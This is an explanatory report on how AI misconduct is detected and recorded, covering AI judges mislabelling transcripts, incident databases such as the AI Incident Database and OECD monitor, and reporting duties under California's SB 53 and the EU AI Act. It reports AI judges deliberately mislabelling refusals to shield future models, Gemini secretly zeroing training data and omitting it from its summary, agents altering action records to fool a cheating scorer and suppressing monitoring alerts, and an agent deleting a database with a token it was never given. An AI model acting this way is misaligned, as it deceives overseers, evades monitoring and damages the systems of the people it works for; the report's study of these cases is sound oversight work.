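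Some judges stated their reasons openly. Mythos Preview wrote in its reasoning that a literal answer would be "non-compliant", discussed how that label would affect future models, and returned "compliant".

Judges from other developers made this mistake in 1 to 14% of readings. Lynch and colleagues warn against ranking developers on these figures, because they chose refusals that Claude models tend to approve of and did not search as hard for subjects that might sway other developers' models. The 90 readings also cover the same 18 transcripts repeatedly, so they do not count as 90 independent tests.

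A stricter definition of compliance lowered the Claude judges' error rates to between 6.7% and 23.3%. Several judges began refusing to give a label, and Mythos Preview returned no valid label in 75.6% of readings. With the original definition and an official option to decline, most Claude judges' answers were refusals, but Sonnet 4.6 still gave the wrong label 26.7% of the time.

The researchers repeated the experiment with an AI auditor that ran a whole test, wrote a report on it and then chose a label. In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 described the model's refusal accurately but labelled it compliant. A database that kept only the label would have lost the accurate description.

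An investigator can avoid telling an AI reader what its verdict will be used for, but this only partly helps. Mythos Preview still mislabelled 27.8% of readings when the prompt did not mention the verdict's consequence.

### Do models protect their makers?

The judging experiment does not show whether models are more lenient towards their own makers, although both the judges and the model they were judging were often Claude. Lynch and colleagues never varied who had made the model in the transcript, and the judges' written reasons were about defending refusals, not Anthropic. There is little direct evidence on how models summarise incidents involving their own makers. A good test would give models from several developers the same incident report, changing only the company's name, and record which facts each summary omitted.

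So far there are only hints. METR's AI analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about, but some of those agents ran on the same model as the analysts, not just one from the same maker. A test by Anthropic points the other way. Anthropic inserted a question into Mythos 5's transcript, just after a key decision, asking whether the reasoning so far had been biased. Mythos 5 admitted bias in about 23% of its answers, while Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, newer models from the same company, did so nearly every time. However, the newer models were answering as if the conduct had been their own, not as outside readers.

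The evidence is clearer that agents can leave misconduct out of summaries of their own work. In a simulated AI laboratory, Lynch and colleagues gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a training experiment it had objected to. The model secretly replaced the key data with zeros, let the run finish and posted a summary reporting success. When the project lead asked whether the summary had left out any local changes, it disclosed what it had done. Gemini interfered secretly in 11 of 20 runs, while the eleven other models did so in one of 220 runs combined. However, the researchers had developed the scenario partly by testing it on Gemini, which also suspected a test more often than the others. The episode suggests asking an agent specific questions about what its summary omits and checking the answers against the files.

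### Is an imperfect reader better than none?

The first reason to use AI readers is that there are too many transcripts for people to read. If a person could judge a transcript in one minute, reading the 9.2 million that Anthropic flagged would take about 85 years of full-time work, and a minute is far too short for runs like the four incidents, which lasted 10 to 34 hours each. Speed also matters to the victims. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the break-ins, and might never have learned of them without the search. Before July, Anthropic had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts, after the tests had finished, and the January incident went undiscovered for about seven months.

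Human readers make mistakes too. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reported that the scan was needed to find the incidents, but Anthropic already knew of all four before the scan began.

Consistency is a more doubtful advantage. An AI reader does not get bored after the thousandth transcript, and Peters and Chin-Yee found no significant change when they repeated some of their tests. But *Not too long do read* (2025) reports significant instability in very short AI summaries of scientific papers, including extreme variation in length. Even a perfectly consistent reader would repeat the same mistake in all 9.2 million transcripts, whereas a team of people would probably make different ones.

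The case for using AI to search logs seems overwhelming, because otherwise most of them usually go unread. It is much weaker for having AI write the final account of what happened and why, because by then there may be only seven transcripts left, and people can read the important parts themselves.

### Measuring misses with planted cases

The most direct way to find out how much a search misses is to hide known cases in the material and count how many it finds. For example, an auditor could plant 200 transcripts of misconduct among a company's ten million (both numbers are invented) and run a two-stage search like Anthropic's.

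| Kind of planted case | Planted | Passed the first filter | Found by the AI reader | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent admits the violation in its reasoning | 100 | 99 | 98 | 98% |
| Only the commands reveal the violation | 60 | 54 | 50 | 83% |
| Agent describes the violation as routine | 40 | 27 | 22 | 55% |
| All | 200 | 180 | 170 | 85% |

The search as a whole finds 85% of the planted cases, with a margin of error of about five percentage points. If the auditor had planted her cases after the first filter, she would have measured only the AI reader and reported 94%, since it found 170 of 180 cases. Anthropic made a similar correction in April, clarifying in the change log of its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that it had tested one key component of its monitoring system, not the full system, against deliberate attempts to defeat it.

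Suppose the same search also turns up 34 real cases. Dividing 34 by 0.85 gives 40, so the auditor might conclude that it missed about six. That would be right only if the real cases were as easy to find as the planted ones. She does better to sort the 34 by kind and divide each group by its own rate:

- 10 admitted cases: 10 ÷ 0.98 ≈ 10
- 8 cases visible only in the commands: 8 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 10
- 16 cases described as routine: 16 ÷ 0.55 ≈ 29

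The total is now about 49 cases, so the search probably missed around 15. Most of those would be cases in which the agent made its conduct sound normal, which are the ones an investigator would least want to miss.

The accuracy of the estimate depends on the planted cases. These can't include kinds of misconduct that nobody has thought of, and transcripts written by an AI may be easier for another AI to spot than real ones. Real incidents are a better basis for planted cases. Anthropic has published the Mythos 5 transcript, which other developers could adapt.

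Planting false transcripts can also ruin an archive of evidence, so the auditor should work on a copy and keep a list of what she added. If she gives an outsider a hash of that list before the search starts, nobody can later drop misses from the results without being detected.

### Links, second readers and spot checks

Linking each claim to the passage that supports it makes a summary much quicker to check, but somebody still has to follow the links. In one answer that the European broadcasters examined, Gemini attributed a claim to Radio France but linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the information. It also added words to a direct quotation. A simple program could catch both faults by checking whether the quoted words appear in the linked source. But a reader has to decide whether a genuine passage supports the claim, and checking the links won't reveal facts that the summary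 left out.

A second AI reader can catch cases that the first misses. If two readers each miss 15% of cases and their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only about 2%. If they miss the same cases, the second adds nothing. Models from different developers should make less similar mistakes, and the judging experiment gives some reason to expect this, since the sentence that swayed the Claude judges had much less effect on the others. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) finds that models with similar test scores can still differ enough to change the conclusions of scientific research. An investigator should therefore send the transcripts on which two readers disagree to a person, instead of keeping whichever answer she prefers.

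People can also check a random sample of the AI's work to measure how often its summaries contain errors. Those errors are common enough to turn up in a few hundred summaries, but a sample that small can easily miss rare incidents, as the discarded transcripts illustrate. Human reviewers make mistakes too: Anthropic found that they had sometimes dismissed correct warnings from its automated monitors about flawed training environments, which then stayed in use for longer than they should have. It is worth having a second person review a share of dismissed warnings without knowing the first reviewer's decision.

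Keeping the prompts, model versions and settings takes almost no effort, and the experiments show that error rates can depend heavily on them. One sentence about consequences changed Opus 4.8's error rate by 71 percentage points. The limit on the length of its answers also mattered. Lynch and colleagues measured an error rate of 50.0% with a limit of 10,000 tokens, because some readings ran out of space before the judge reached its label. The rate was 74.4% with a limit of 32,000 tokens.

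The prompt can also reveal what a custodian wanted. In another of their simulations, a company founder asked an AI agent to tidy up files in a way that would hide a payment to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered the company's records in all 20 runs, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash did so in none. Someone who received only the tidied files would see no sign that anything was missing, but the founder's request would reveal it. Investigators should also keep the AI's original output, because developers retire old models, which may make it impossible to run the same prompt again.

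## What do public incident databases record, and what do they miss?

Journalists, officials and researchers who want to know what AI systems have done wrong mostly turn to public databases, which draw chiefly on the news. People write the entries in the AI Incident Database, while software writes those in the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify the entries in the AI Incident Database and collects no incidents of its own.

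### How an entry is made

Sean McGregor, a machine learning safety researcher, started work on the AI Incident Database in 2018. Aviation had become safer by studying its past accidents, and AI had no comparable record. Anyone can submit a news story, court filing or company statement. According to *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), editors save the full text as a report and check whether the event already has an entry. If so, they attach the report to it, so one incident can have many reports. If not, they create a new incident with a number, title, date and description of about 500 characters. They add words such as "reportedly" where the facts are still only alleged.

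An event counts as an incident if it harmed, or nearly harmed, someone or something, and the harm would probably not have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Dangers that have not yet harmed anyone are "issues". In *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) trace this category to a backlog of submissions that were informative about AI's risks but did not qualify as incidents. They also introduced "variants", which are repeats of a known incident with the same system and similar causes and harms.

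The AI Incident Database depends on very few people. Its *About* page lists two incident editors, Daniel Atherton and McGregor, and credits Atherton with 902 new incidents, more than half of the total. One editor probably applies the rules more consistently than a large team would, but the database will lack the kinds of incidents he tends to overlook.

The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* automatically gathers news articles and sorts the events they report into incidents, where harm has happened, and hazards, where it plausibly could. AI writes each event's summary and the reasons for its classification. In mid-September 2026, the monitor listed about 17,600 incidents and hazards, more than ten times as many as the AI Incident Database.

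Looser definitions explain part of that difference. Eight of 17 consecutive entries dated 12 to 14 September were hazards, and nothing had gone wrong in any of them. They covered a Chinese minister's warning about foreign spies, a UN appeal for regulation, the launch of a new Meta product and similar news.

Another collection, AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies), holds more than 2,000 incidents, according to *When AI Fails, What Works?* (Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues, 2026). The paper pooled articles from the OECD, MIT and AIAAIC and found that the projects define harm, risk and incident differently. Adding up or comparing their totals therefore makes little sense.

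### PocketOS in two databases

Both main databases have an entry on the deletion of PocketOS's data in April 2026. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1469*, and the OECD's entry agree on who deleted what but differ on almost everything else.

| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "… Was Reportedly Deleted by Cursor AI Agent …" | "AI Coding Agent Deletes …" |
| Date | 24 April | 27 April |
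| Cause | Agent used an access token with broad permissions | Agent misinterpreted a routine task |
| Industry | Car rental | Real estate, IT hosting |
| Recovery | Railway helped recover the data | Not mentioned |
| Certainty | "Reportedly", "alleged" | Stated as fact |

The OECD's date is presumably that of the news coverage. The "real estate" label is wrong. The summary calls PocketOS a "rental management platform", which may have led the software to classify it as a home rental business. Anyone searching the monitor for car rental incidents would probably miss this one.

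The disagreement about the cause is more serious because it affects whether the event looks like misconduct. An agent that misinterprets a task has made a mistake, but Cybersecurity News' *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) describes worse conduct. The agent ran into a problem with its credentials, decided to solve it by deleting a storage volume, and searched the code until it found a token that nobody had given it for the job, in a file unrelated to its task.

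That article is one of three attached to the AI Incident Database's entry. All three draw on the same social media post by PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, so together they provide roughly one independent account. *Claude-Powered AI Agent Deletes Production Database in 9 Seconds*, published by MITSMR Middle East, also draws on that post.

News stories also contain mistakes that can carry over into a database. Cybersecurity News dates the deletion to "Friday, April 25", but April 25 was a Saturday, and the article later places the deletion one day after 23 April. Tech.co's *An AI Agent Wiped an Entire Company Database* (2026) wrongly says that Anthropic operates Cursor, which is made by a separate company, Anysphere. The human editors avoided both errors.

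Their entry also displays labels from MIT's classifier, with "AI" as the main cause and "lack of capability or robustness" as the type of risk. Because the labels allow only one main cause, they omit Railway's part in the loss. Railway's token gave access to far more than the job it was created for, and Railway stored its backups with the data they were supposed to protect. The database's automatic list of similar incidents is even less useful. It includes a badly balanced video game, a security robot that fell into a fountain and the theft of cryptocurrency from a fund called The DAO.

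### Split, merged and overstated events

The OECD's list for those three days in September contains other errors that a human editor would probably have caught. Two entries dated 12 September appear to cover the same news, that the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI wanted to slow down AI development. An entry dated 14 September merges separate break-ins by the two companies' models into one incident, which it places in Israel. The AI-written reasons for that entry are about attackers who use AI to find weaknesses faster, not the break-ins.

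Another entry is titled "AI Tools Breach Ballot Secrecy in Georgia Voting System". According to its summary, researchers demonstrated that AI assistants could exploit a flaw in the equipment. The monitor counts this as harm that has already happened. Atherton and McGregor would generally class a demonstration as an issue unless somebody had used the flaw against a real target.

The monitor also counted Iowa's plan for spending a legal settlement with Meta as a new incident. The AI Incident Database normally groups a settlement with the event that led to it, so that lawsuits and fines over one harm are not counted as separate incidents.

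These are conspicuous examples from a short stretch of the list, so they can't be used to estimate an error rate. Someone could estimate it with fairly little work by checking a few hundred random entries against their source articles.

### Does MIT's classifier agree with experts?

*Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes how the MIT tracker worked at first. A Claude model summarised the reports on each incident, listed the harms and assigned categories of risk. In a second request, the model rated the severity of each harm using only the list, because commentary in the news reports had led to wrong ratings. The tool also saved a short reason for each decision so that people could investigate mistakes. Spot checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's.

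MIT now claims that the tool's agreement with expert consensus is "comparable to the agreement between 2 independent human experts". The evidence comes from a pilot study, MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), in which two reviewers independently classified ten incidents, then discussed their differences and agreed on a consensus. MIT compared the classifications of eight language models with that consensus.

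For ratings with a natural order, MIT used quadratic weighted kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, and penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Agreement between the two experts was only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the risk levels of the EU's AI Act. Several models matched or beat the experts on severity, but this is less impressive than it sounds because the experts agreed so little with each other.

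On the EU risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. Claude Opus 4.6 then read the models' reasoning, focusing on the ratings that differed from the experts', and suggested five clarifications to the instructions. With all five added, Opus 4.6 matched or exceeded the experts' agreement on every scheme. But MIT tested the new instructions on the same ten incidents it had used to write them, so the results may overstate how well the instructions would work on other incidents.

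The comparison is also slightly biased towards the models, because MIT compared the experts' first attempts with each other but compared the models with a consensus from which discussion had probably removed some mistakes. With only ten incidents, changing one answer moves the agreement rate by ten percentage points. MIT acknowledges that the sample was small and plans a larger study, with some incidents held back for testing. Until then, its claim is plausible but unproven. The labels are good enough for finding incidents, but it would be risky to conclude from them that AI incidents are becoming more severe.

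### What the editors learned about uncertainty

Some difficulties would remain even with perfect classifiers. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviews seven years of work on the database, which then held just over 750 incidents.

It can be hard for database editors to decide when an incident began and what counts as a single incident. In the Netherlands, the authorities wrongly accused families of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the authorities introduced the algorithm's faulty parts, and the harm continued for years, with some families losing their children to foster care. Editors also had to choose between one entry for the whole scandal and one for each family. Other harms, such as those from a recommendation system that spreads election falsehoods, may be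 visible only across a whole society.

Other facts may be impossible to establish. Nobody can rerun the past without the AI system to see whether the harm would still have happened, and Paeth and colleagues note that even a developer's logs may be inadequate, corrupted or destroyed. They recommend recording the uncertainty. One classification scheme used with the database marks each technical cause as known or only potential. This is more informative than putting "reportedly" in an incident's title, which does not show which part of the story is in doubt.

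The 2026 guide settles some of these questions. Editors now use the date of the harmful event if they can, then the date of the first known harm, and a news story's publication date only as a last resort. A long campaign and one notable episode within it can each have an entry. But the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* page still describes its criteria as "adaptive", with a growing set of rules, so totals from different years are not fully comparable.

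### Incidents that never reach a database

Atherton and McGregor expect wealthy countries, famous companies, spectacular events and English-language news to be overrepresented among recorded incidents. A search of local news can show how much is missed. At least 15 of the 148 incidents added from May to July 2026 concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) explains that this cluster partly reflects his own research. Stories about fake election videos had prompted him to search Kosovo's local coverage and work backwards in time. Kosovo probably isn't unusually prone to AI incidents, and a similar search in other small countries would presumably turn up many more.

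Companies know about incidents that no journalist has heard of, but they have strong reasons to keep quiet. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, argues that a written account of how a product hurt somebody is what an opposing lawyer would want to find. He had hoped companies and governments would share incident data, but concedes that after eight years they mostly have not. He now advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements without adding to the company's liability. That might make products safer, but outsiders would learn nothing from it. Laws in the EU and California require some reports to the authorities, but only for the most serious cases.

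Near misses are also underrepresented, partly by design. The AI Incident Database counts a near miss if something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a worker cutting the power to a dangerous robot. If a built-in safeguard worked as intended, the event usually doesn't count. For example, a safeguard stopped Claude Mythos Preview from posting a forbidden comment on GitHub, and that attempt would probably not qualify.

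This rule makes sense for a catalogue of harm, but it leaves a serious gap for the study of misconduct, because blocked attempts are some of the best evidence of what agents will try to do. The 96 OpenAI transcripts with altered records of actions probably would not have qualified for an entry on their own either, since the alterations harmed nobody outside the test.

### Why a rising count may not mean rising danger

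The AI Incident Database is growing quickly. The site Globaia, citing Stanford's AI Index, reports fewer than 100 incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. The AI Incident Database's *Blog* reports just over 60 new incidents for June and July 2025, or about 30 a month. From May to July 2026, the rate was about 49 a month.

But 88 of the 148 incidents added in those three months took place before May 2026, according to the dates in Atherton's list. Forty-one took place in 2025, so the total for that year was still rising more than six months after it ended. Two are dated 1 January 2020, which looks like a placeholder.

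Incidents of very different sizes can also each get a single entry. Entry 1604 covers the attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 agents joined, while entry 1607 covers a Canadian politician who read out a chatbot's leftover instructions during a speech.

Incident counts can also rise because more people use AI every year. Suppose databases record 100 incidents in a year when ten million people use agents, and 200 the next year, when 40 million do. The number of recorded incidents per user has halved even though the total has doubled. Atherton and McGregor warn against treating their counts as safety rates without a defensible measure of how much people use each system.

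The OECD notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share is no more reliable than the incident count as a measure of danger, because it also falls whenever newspapers print more about AI companies' stock prices. Neither measure shows that AI is becoming safer. Danger could be rising faster than the count if most of the new incidents happen inside companies.

### Estimating how many incidents are missing

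Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and then counting the marked fish in a second catch. This method, called capture-recapture, can also be applied to two lists of incidents.

Suppose one database lists 300 incidents from a certain year, another lists 200, and 60 appear in both (again, invented numbers). The first database contains 60 of the second one's 200 incidents, or 30%. If the second list is a fair sample of all incidents, the first should also contain about 30% of the total:

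total ≈ 300 ÷ 0.30 = 300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 440 different incidents (300 + 200 − 60), so about 560 would be missing from both. Chance alone makes the estimate uncertain by roughly 200 in either direction.

A bigger problem is that the calculation assumes the lists are independent, meaning that being in one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be in the other. Databases that draw on the same newspapers break this assumption. If there were really 2,500 incidents, the first list would hold 12% of them and the second 8%, and independent lists would share only about 24 (2,500 × 0.12 × 0.08). Shared news sources could easily raise that to 60, because widely reported incidents are likely to reach both databases. The calculation would then give 1,000, which is far too low. It also leaves out incidents that had no chance of reaching either list, such as those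 a company kept secret.

Poor matching instead makes the estimate too high. If differences in dates and descriptions, like those for PocketOS, left 20 of the 60 shared incidents unmatched, the estimate would rise from 1,000 to 1,500. An investigator should therefore match the incidents by hand before trusting the result.

The MIT tracker is no use as a second list because all its incidents come from the AI Incident Database. A list that does not depend on the news, such as insurance claims or a cloud provider's records of customers' requests to recover deleted data, would be much better.

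### Can somebody change an entry unnoticed?

Editors often have good reasons to change an entry. The AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* page, which collects incidents involving that company, at first listed one report on the deletion and later three. The database once classed the software as an "Agentic AI system", but the entry now uses "AI agent systems" and "Enterprise AI systems". Atherton also warns that titles may change as the editors review older records.

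Each entry links to its history, and the editors' rules forbid changing which events it covers without leaving a note. Other changes are harder to follow. If editors merge two records that they think describe the same company, they cannot undo the merge through the ordinary interface. The merge can also raise a company's incident count without any new incident. If later evidence undermines the claim that AI was involved, editors may remove the entry from the incident collection.

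A company named in an entry can submit a public response. The AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident Response"* page gives the example of Knightscope, whose security robot collided with a 16-month-old boy at a shopping centre in 2016. The company apologised but stressed that its robots had driven 25,000 miles without a reported incident. Attaching such a statement is safer than rewriting the description to suit the company, because readers can see which claims come from the company. Editors may still revise a description if a company supplies new facts.

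In *Funding the AIID*, McGregor (2026) offers sponsors from the AI safety and compliance industry "direct input into the development of the database". These companies sell protection against AI incidents, so they benefit if incidents look common. There is no sign that this has affected any entry, but it is another reason to make changes to the database visible.

The editors save each report's full text and must not paraphrase it, so dead links are less of a problem. They also remove tracking tags from web addresses. The guide's example is a tag showing that the link came from ChatGPT. Deleting it makes the address tidier but removes a clue that a chatbot found the source. That clue would help anyone studying whether chatbots influence what gets into the database.

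The best protection against unnoticed changes is that anyone can download a dated snapshot of the whole database and compare it with a later one. This works only if somebody trustworthy has kept the earlier copy. The editors could remove the need to trust whoever kept it, at almost no cost, by sending a hash of each snapshot to an outside timestamping service.

The automated projects are harder to check. The OECD's PocketOS entry shows no revision history, so a reader cannot tell whether the summary has changed since April. MIT plans to reclassify the entire AI Incident Database with a newer model and revised instructions. Many incidents may then change category or severity at once, so anyone citing a trend from the tracker should note the date and keep a copy of the data.

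## Which incidents must be reported by law, and who may read the reports?

Public databases mostly contain incidents that journalists have learned about, so a company that keeps an incident quiet can usually keep it out of them. A law can require the company to report it. California passed the first such law for advanced AI in the United States in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. The attack on Hugging Face was the law's first big test, and state officials concluded that OpenAI had not been required to report it.

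### What California's SB 53 requires

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) applies to companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 calculations. They must report every "critical safety incident" to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. The term covers four kinds of event.

| Event | Harm required |
|---|---|
| Somebody accesses, changes or copies a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) without permission | Death or bodily injury |
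| A catastrophic risk comes true | Harm on the scale of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage |
| The developer loses control of a model | Death or bodily injury |
| A model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring | None, but the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

The developer has 15 days from discovering the incident to report it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. An event that fits none of the four categories doesn't trigger the 24-hour deadline, even if it is dangerous.

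The reporting form must cover the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model. A developer could fit all this into one paragraph. The law does not require the developer to name the model, attach any logs or say how it found out about the incident.

A developer that learns more after filing may amend its report but does not have to. In the Hugging Face case, METR's investigators came across the altered transcripts only on their third visit, in August. If OpenAI had filed a report in July, it would not have been required to add that discovery.

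Only the Attorney General can sue over a missing report, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. The penalty applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so one violation costs at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the campaign group ARI objects that the state has no systematic way to verify compliance and has to rely on news reports, tips from employees and the Attorney General's suspicions. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the State Assembly's privacy committee, told a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

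### Did the Hugging Face attack qualify?

Under California's AI law, an incident in the deception category can be reportable even if it injures no one. That category excludes only deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", meaning deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* was therefore too broad when it reported in July that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. It was also too broad in reporting that developers must report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm.

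KQED's conclusion may still be right. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, went through the definition clause by clause. They ruled out the three categories that require serious harm, then considered each part of the deception category. They thought the attack arguably fell outside the exclusion for evaluations. They were unsure about deception, because in July nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. They found the increase in catastrophic risk the hardest part to satisfy, since the attack injured nobody and did limited financial damage.

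The evidence of deception is much stronger now. METR's investigators found 96 transcripts with altered records of actions, and the agents' stated aim was to fool an automated scorer they expected to check for cheating. Altering records for that purpose is fairly clearly a deceptive technique, and a program that checks for cheating is arguably a form of monitoring. OpenAI's test had no such check, but the definition does not require the deception to succeed.

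The July attack probably did not meet the last part, though it came much closer than KQED's summary suggests. The law's definition of catastrophic risk mentions cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight and models that evade their developer's control, and the attack involved both. But the risk must be of more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage, and the deception itself must demonstrate that this risk increased. The alterations that investigators found were small, obvious tests.

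The state reached its view before most of this evidence was public. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold". OpenAI and the METR investigators published their reports 16 days later. The Office has since told Mission Local that the law is not meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company, but that doesn't answer the question about deception.

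A later disclosure may fit the definition better. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Those agents were interfering with monitoring, and they did so during internal use rather than in a test designed to provoke deception. A report to the state might contain the details needed to judge whether they deceived anyone and whether this raised the risk of catastrophe. The public has no right to see such a report or to know whether OpenAI filed one.

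Arnold and Llerena identify a deeper fault in the definition. Reports are supposed to inform the government, but a developer has to investigate deception and catastrophic risk before it knows whether it must report. They would prefer a lower threshold that covers unexpected events, signs of advanced hacking or biological capabilities, and failures of safeguards. This would give officials more reports to read. But the state's Attorney General counts at least 80 occasions on which OpenAI lost control of its agents during testing, and even 80 short reports from one company would not overwhelm a state agency.

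### The clock starts at discovery

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. Anthropic disclosed this 83 days later, on 9 October, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*. The police had marked the tip as spam. Fortune reported that they called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", which suggests that they heard about it in the second half of September.

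A false tip falls far outside SB 53's definition, but it shows how little a deadline of 15 days from discovery can achieve. If that deadline had applied, Anthropic could have discovered the tip as late as 24 September and still reported it on time on 9 October. A company that searches its transcripts once every three months could meet every deadline and still report an incident up to 105 days after it happened, and a company that never searches may never have anything to report.

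It is also unclear what a company has to discover before the reporting deadline starts to run. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on 20 July, so a 15-day deadline counted from that date would have expired on 4 August. But its staff had seen agents using Artifactory as a message board in May and June without recognising what it meant. If the 15 days were counted from those first sightings, the deadline would have passed before the attack was over. Counting only from when staff understand what they have seen would let a company report later if it investigates slowly.

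SB 53's form makes the reporting deadline harder to enforce because it asks for the date of the incident but not the date the company discovered it. An official who receives a report in October about an event in July can't tell from the form whether the report is late. Requiring the discovery date and a sentence on how the company found the incident would take little extra work, and would show over time which companies find their own incidents and which learn of them from victims.

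The alternative is a duty to look. OpenAI asked for one on 21 August, in a LinkedIn post about amending SB 53.

### OpenAI's proposal and California's lawsuit

According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the post called for developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for signs that they might break through another organisation's security and expose its confidential data. It also asked for stronger cybersecurity during model development. On 3 August, Hugging Face's chief executive had called for a law that would force AI companies to disclose hacks by their agents.

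OpenAI added a reporting duty to its public position in September. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, wrote that a developer should have to promptly notify an organisation in writing if a model gets past its security controls and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential data. This duty would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. It would also help victims who haven't noticed a break-in, such as two of the organisations that Claude attacked.

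The proposal is a good way to get damage repaired, but it is weak as a record of misconduct because the notice would go to the victim rather than the public. It also would not cover the false police tip, because Claude bypassed no security control to send it, or the 96 altered transcripts, because they belonged to OpenAI.

Some critics doubt OpenAI's motives. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, says the extra costs could protect OpenAI from smaller competitors, though he accepts that the safeguards might also be necessary. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI did not support SB 53 until after the governor signed it. OpenAI also made its request in the last days of the legislative session.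 Lehane endorsed four other California bills on 9 September, after the legislature had passed them, but as he describes them, none would widen SB 53's definition of an incident.

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The California Attorney General's announcement, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), gives two much older legal grounds for the suit. One is public nuisance, the argument that OpenAI's testing endangered the public. The other is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which bans illegal, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The announcement does not accuse OpenAI of failing to file a report under SB 53. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

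According to Boone, the complaint alleges that OpenAI's models "conceal and attempt to deceive monitors about their misbehavior". This is close to the wording of SB 53's deception category, so one part of the state government is now alleging a kind of conduct that another part decided it did not need reported. OpenAI can contest the allegations, but the case may produce more records than SB 53 would have. The Attorney General served a subpoena on OpenAI on 30 September, whereas SB 53 would have entitled the state to four short answers.

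### The EU's two reporting duties

Article 73 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes certain uses in hiring, education, policing and critical infrastructure. A serious incident is one that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. This threshold is far lower than California's 50 casualties.

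The company that supplies the system must report an incident as soon as it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the system and the incident. It must do so within 15 days of becoming aware of the incident, or within 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement. It can send an incomplete report and complete it later.

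Article 73 also protects the evidence. The company must investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, its investigation may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This matters for AI because engineers naturally respond to a misbehaving agent by changing its instructions or retraining the model, after which nobody can rerun the original. Anthropic could correct its explanation of the Claude incidents largely because it could restart the same models from points in the old transcripts. SB 53 has no equivalent rule. The European rule still has a gap, because the company can make such changes once it has informed the authorities, without waiting for permission.

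Hardly anyone has to follow Article 73 yet. It was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. But on 27 July, a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus came into force (Lewis Silkin, 2026). It postponed the main rules on high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for specified uses, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The summary in Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives no new date for Article 73. The article may therefore technically apply already, but it is hard to see whom it binds until the rules that define which systems it covers take effect.

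The European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced a draft of the guidelines, with a reporting template, on 26 September 2025. Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but no final version appears to have come out.

Developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the AI Act describes as posing "systemic risk", already have a separate reporting duty. Article 55, as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, requires them to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay" to the AI Office, the Commission's AI regulator. This duty took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026.

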